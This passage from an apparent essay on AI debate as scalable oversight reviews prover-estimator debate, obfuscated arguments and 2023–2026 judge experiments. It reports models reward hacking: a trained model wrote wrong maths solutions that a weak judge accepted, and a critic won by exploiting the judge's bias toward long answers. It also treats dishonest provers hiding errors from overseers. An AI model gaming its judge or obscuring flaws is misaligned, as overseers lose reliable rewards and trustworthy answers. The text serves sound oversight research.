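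1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, with a rule for combining their answers, such as that all of them must be true.
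3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one affects the others.
4. A computer draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns them into 1 (the claim is true) or 0 (it is false). If Alice named the direction of Bob's error correctly, she gains the difference between this result and his earlier probability. If she named the wrong direction, she loses the difference. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
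5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with larger rewards.
6. At the bottom, the judge decides whether one small claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Step 4 penalises Bob for inconsistency. Suppose he says a claim is 90 per cent likely, then gives probabilities for the subclaims that imply it is only 40 per cent likely. Alice can say 90 per cent was too high and gain 0.5 on average.

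To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice splits the possible factors of a large number into eight intervals, and the judge is able to check any one of them. Bob knows the number is not prime, so he gives her claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with his 0, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. It also gives each interval a 7/8 chance of containing no factor. Alice picks an interval and says that 7/8 is too low. She gains 1/8 if the interval has no factor and loses 7/8 if it has one. Since she is guessing, her average reward is

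7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0

Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the interval containing the factor, and Alice would have won seven times out of eight.

If Alice knows where the factor is, she can choose a safe interval and gain 1/8 every time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with limited extra computation, Bob can produce probabilities that Alice can hardly exploit on average. The limit is high because it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. For eight subclaims, this factor is about 17 million. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the right answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find a good strategy some other way.

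In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou made the first attempt to train language models to play this game, using questions about long texts. The training failed even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's guarantees and the way training changes a model, and not just to the size of the models. One failed attempt doesn't rule out the method, but so far the evidence for it is mathematical.

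### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

This protection also puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose Alice is right and her argument has 100 steps that must all hold. Bob can falsely say that exactly one step is wrong and that he has no idea which, so he gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. That is only one percentage point too low, so Alice can win back very little whichever step she picks.

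Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim has the wrong answer. An argument is stable with parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) if, however the mistakes are connected,

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that the conclusion can't be in serious doubt unless some of the subclaims are too. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug show it works. If 66 of 99 studies support the drug, at least 17 of the 66 have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Bob can deny the conclusion only by giving the supporting studies, on average, about a 26 per cent chance of being wrong, which gives Alice something substantial to win.

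*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition in a simpler game. After Alice splits a claim, Bob can either show that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or choose a subclaim to pursue. If Alice is lying about the 66 studies, Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. The table applies the paper's formula to four arguments. The last column assumes the debate continues through five levels with equally stable splits.

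| Alice's argument | Parts that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one debate exposes a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps must all hold | 1 of 100 | 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 1 of 50 | 50 | 1 in 312 million |
| 66 of 99 studies agree | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 1 in 880 |
| 90 of 99 studies agree | 41 of 90 | 2.2 | 1 in 51 |

A few thousand debates would very probably expose a lie in the last two arguments but would not expose one in the first two, so Bob needs the right to object to the split itself. Li and colleagues prove their result for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees its result only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that any method that uses the judge only as a source of answers needs about as many questions as theirs.

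When an argument is unstable, a dishonest prover still cannot expect to win in prover-estimator debate, but an honest one may lose too. The method therefore errs on the side of safety and rejects some correct answers, including answers to many of the tasks that people find hardest to divide. For example, one tunnel that is too low can ruin a tram line however good the other decisions are, and one missed exception changes a tax bill. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which also depend on every step, and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

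Ordinary debate can handle a low tunnel if Bob knows about it. The remaining difficulty arises when a single mistake would ruin an argument and neither debater can say where the mistake would be.

### Experiments with judges

Few experiments test a judge who sees only part of the case. Barnes and Christiano, Guan and Hou, and Ought (in its test with film reviews) divided the argument. In the experiments below, the judge reads the whole debate, so they can show whether an opposing debater helps a weaker judge, but not whether a judge can manage without context.

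*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from debate experiments in 2023 and 2024. These experiments usually compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer unopposed. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges in this situation. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An early attempt to train models as debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen,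 Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report a significant improvement from such training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether debate could supply the rewards for training. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. The table shows how much the judge's score changed compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

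| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are small enough to be chance. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and colleagues found that critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that did not improve, judges often treated the critic's view as testimony to summarise, and checked the solution much less often than without a critic. Sagan had warned of the same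 effect among guards who rely on one another. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compares cooperation between models with debate. It uses 620 cases in which two models gave different answers to a difficult exam question and one of them was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer. When cooperating, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after cooperation and 49.2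 per cent after debate.

The gain was 21.3 percentage points when GLM-4.6 worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 when GPT-4o worked with Claude Sonnet 4. For the second pair, Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different ability. Cooperation did 6.3 per cent better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse with the two stronger groups.

The judge contributed very little to the cooperative results. The models agreed in 607 cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605. Before any discussion, the more accurate model in each pair was right 64.6 per cent of the time on average, so always believing that model would have worked slightly better. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either method. Cooperation looks like a good way to combine the knowledge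 of honest advisers, but as a method of supervision it lacks an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes.

In October, Carro and colleagues compared human judges with models. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a significant change.

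An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not high, since guessing would be right half the time. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject, which helps explain the low starting point. The experiment is fairly good evidence that debate can correct people's false beliefs, but it does not show that a person who has read a debate is a reliable judge. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

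Models gave mixed results as judges. In a version without assigned prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79, although that fall could be due to chance. Having several models deliberate or vote did not significantly improve accuracy, as one would expect if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Training a debater to win

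The debaters in these three studies were off-the-shelf models. Training could make them better debaters, or teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions, and its verdicts served as the reward.

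Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept most of what it had learned. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one, compared with 77.3 per cent when Kenton and colleagues trained it on the correct answers. Keeping that accuracy matters more than raising the peak by two points, because engineers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

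In early runs, the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, but a critic may be unable to explain a complicated fault in so few words. Extra rounds of debate may also help, since they made weak judges harder to exploit in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*.

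### What is left of each loss

In debate, the loss of context affects mainly the judge. Alice can't hide that a tunnel estimate assumes dry ground if Bob has read the survey and gains by mentioning it. But the judge depends on what the debaters choose to show, and short quotes can't convey everything, as Ought found with its film reviews. Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often right to be confident for reasons they cannot break into steps that a layperson could check. An engineer who has priced fifty tunnels may correctly feel that an estimate is too low and still lose the debate. Debate therefore reduces the loss of facts that somebody can quote, but does much less to preserve knowledge that comes from experience.

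Debate is best at reducing the loss from pieces that do not fit together. Bob has a reason to look for mismatches that nobody in a divided organisation has a reason to look for, because he can win by pointing one out. For this to work, the debaters must be able to understand the whole case and the rules must let them object to how claims combine, but the judge does not need to understand the rest of the project. The loss returns when the case is too large for the debaters to understand, or when Alice hides the mismatch in an obfuscated argument.

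Separating planning from doing also does less harm in debate, because each debater splits the argument knowing the whole case and what the opponent has said. A debater can still get stuck with a bad split. When Barnes and Christiano ran a debate on a physics problem about icebergs, the honest side had a sound answer but had relied on a claim that would be hard to support. That side would have needed to go back and reorganise part of the argument, and would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on that claim.

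Responsibility is clearer during a debate than in a chain of workers, because there is a record that Alice made the claim and Bob had the chance to object. A copy of the same model with the opposite reward also comes closer than most human colleagues to Thompson's ideal of an overseer who is both well informed and independent. But as with amplification, a trained system that answers without a debate leaves no such record, and the city would still need a person to take responsibility for the decision to buy the trams.

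Debate deliberately brings back the loss caused by workers' interests, which amplification mostly avoids. Bob looks for faults because he is rewarded for winning, but he is rewarded even if he wins with a false objection, and the judge's verdict is an imperfect measure of who is right. This is the two-task pay problem again, and the long-winded critic shows that it can appear quickly in training. Whether debate is worth this loss depends on how good the judge is. Buhl accordingly lists both good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as requirements for a safety argument based on debate.

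Shared mistakes carry over almost unchanged. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model and both wrongly believe that the ground is dry, neither will raise the subject with the judge. Replacing Bob with another company's model might help, although accurate models from different companies also tend to choose the same wrong answers.
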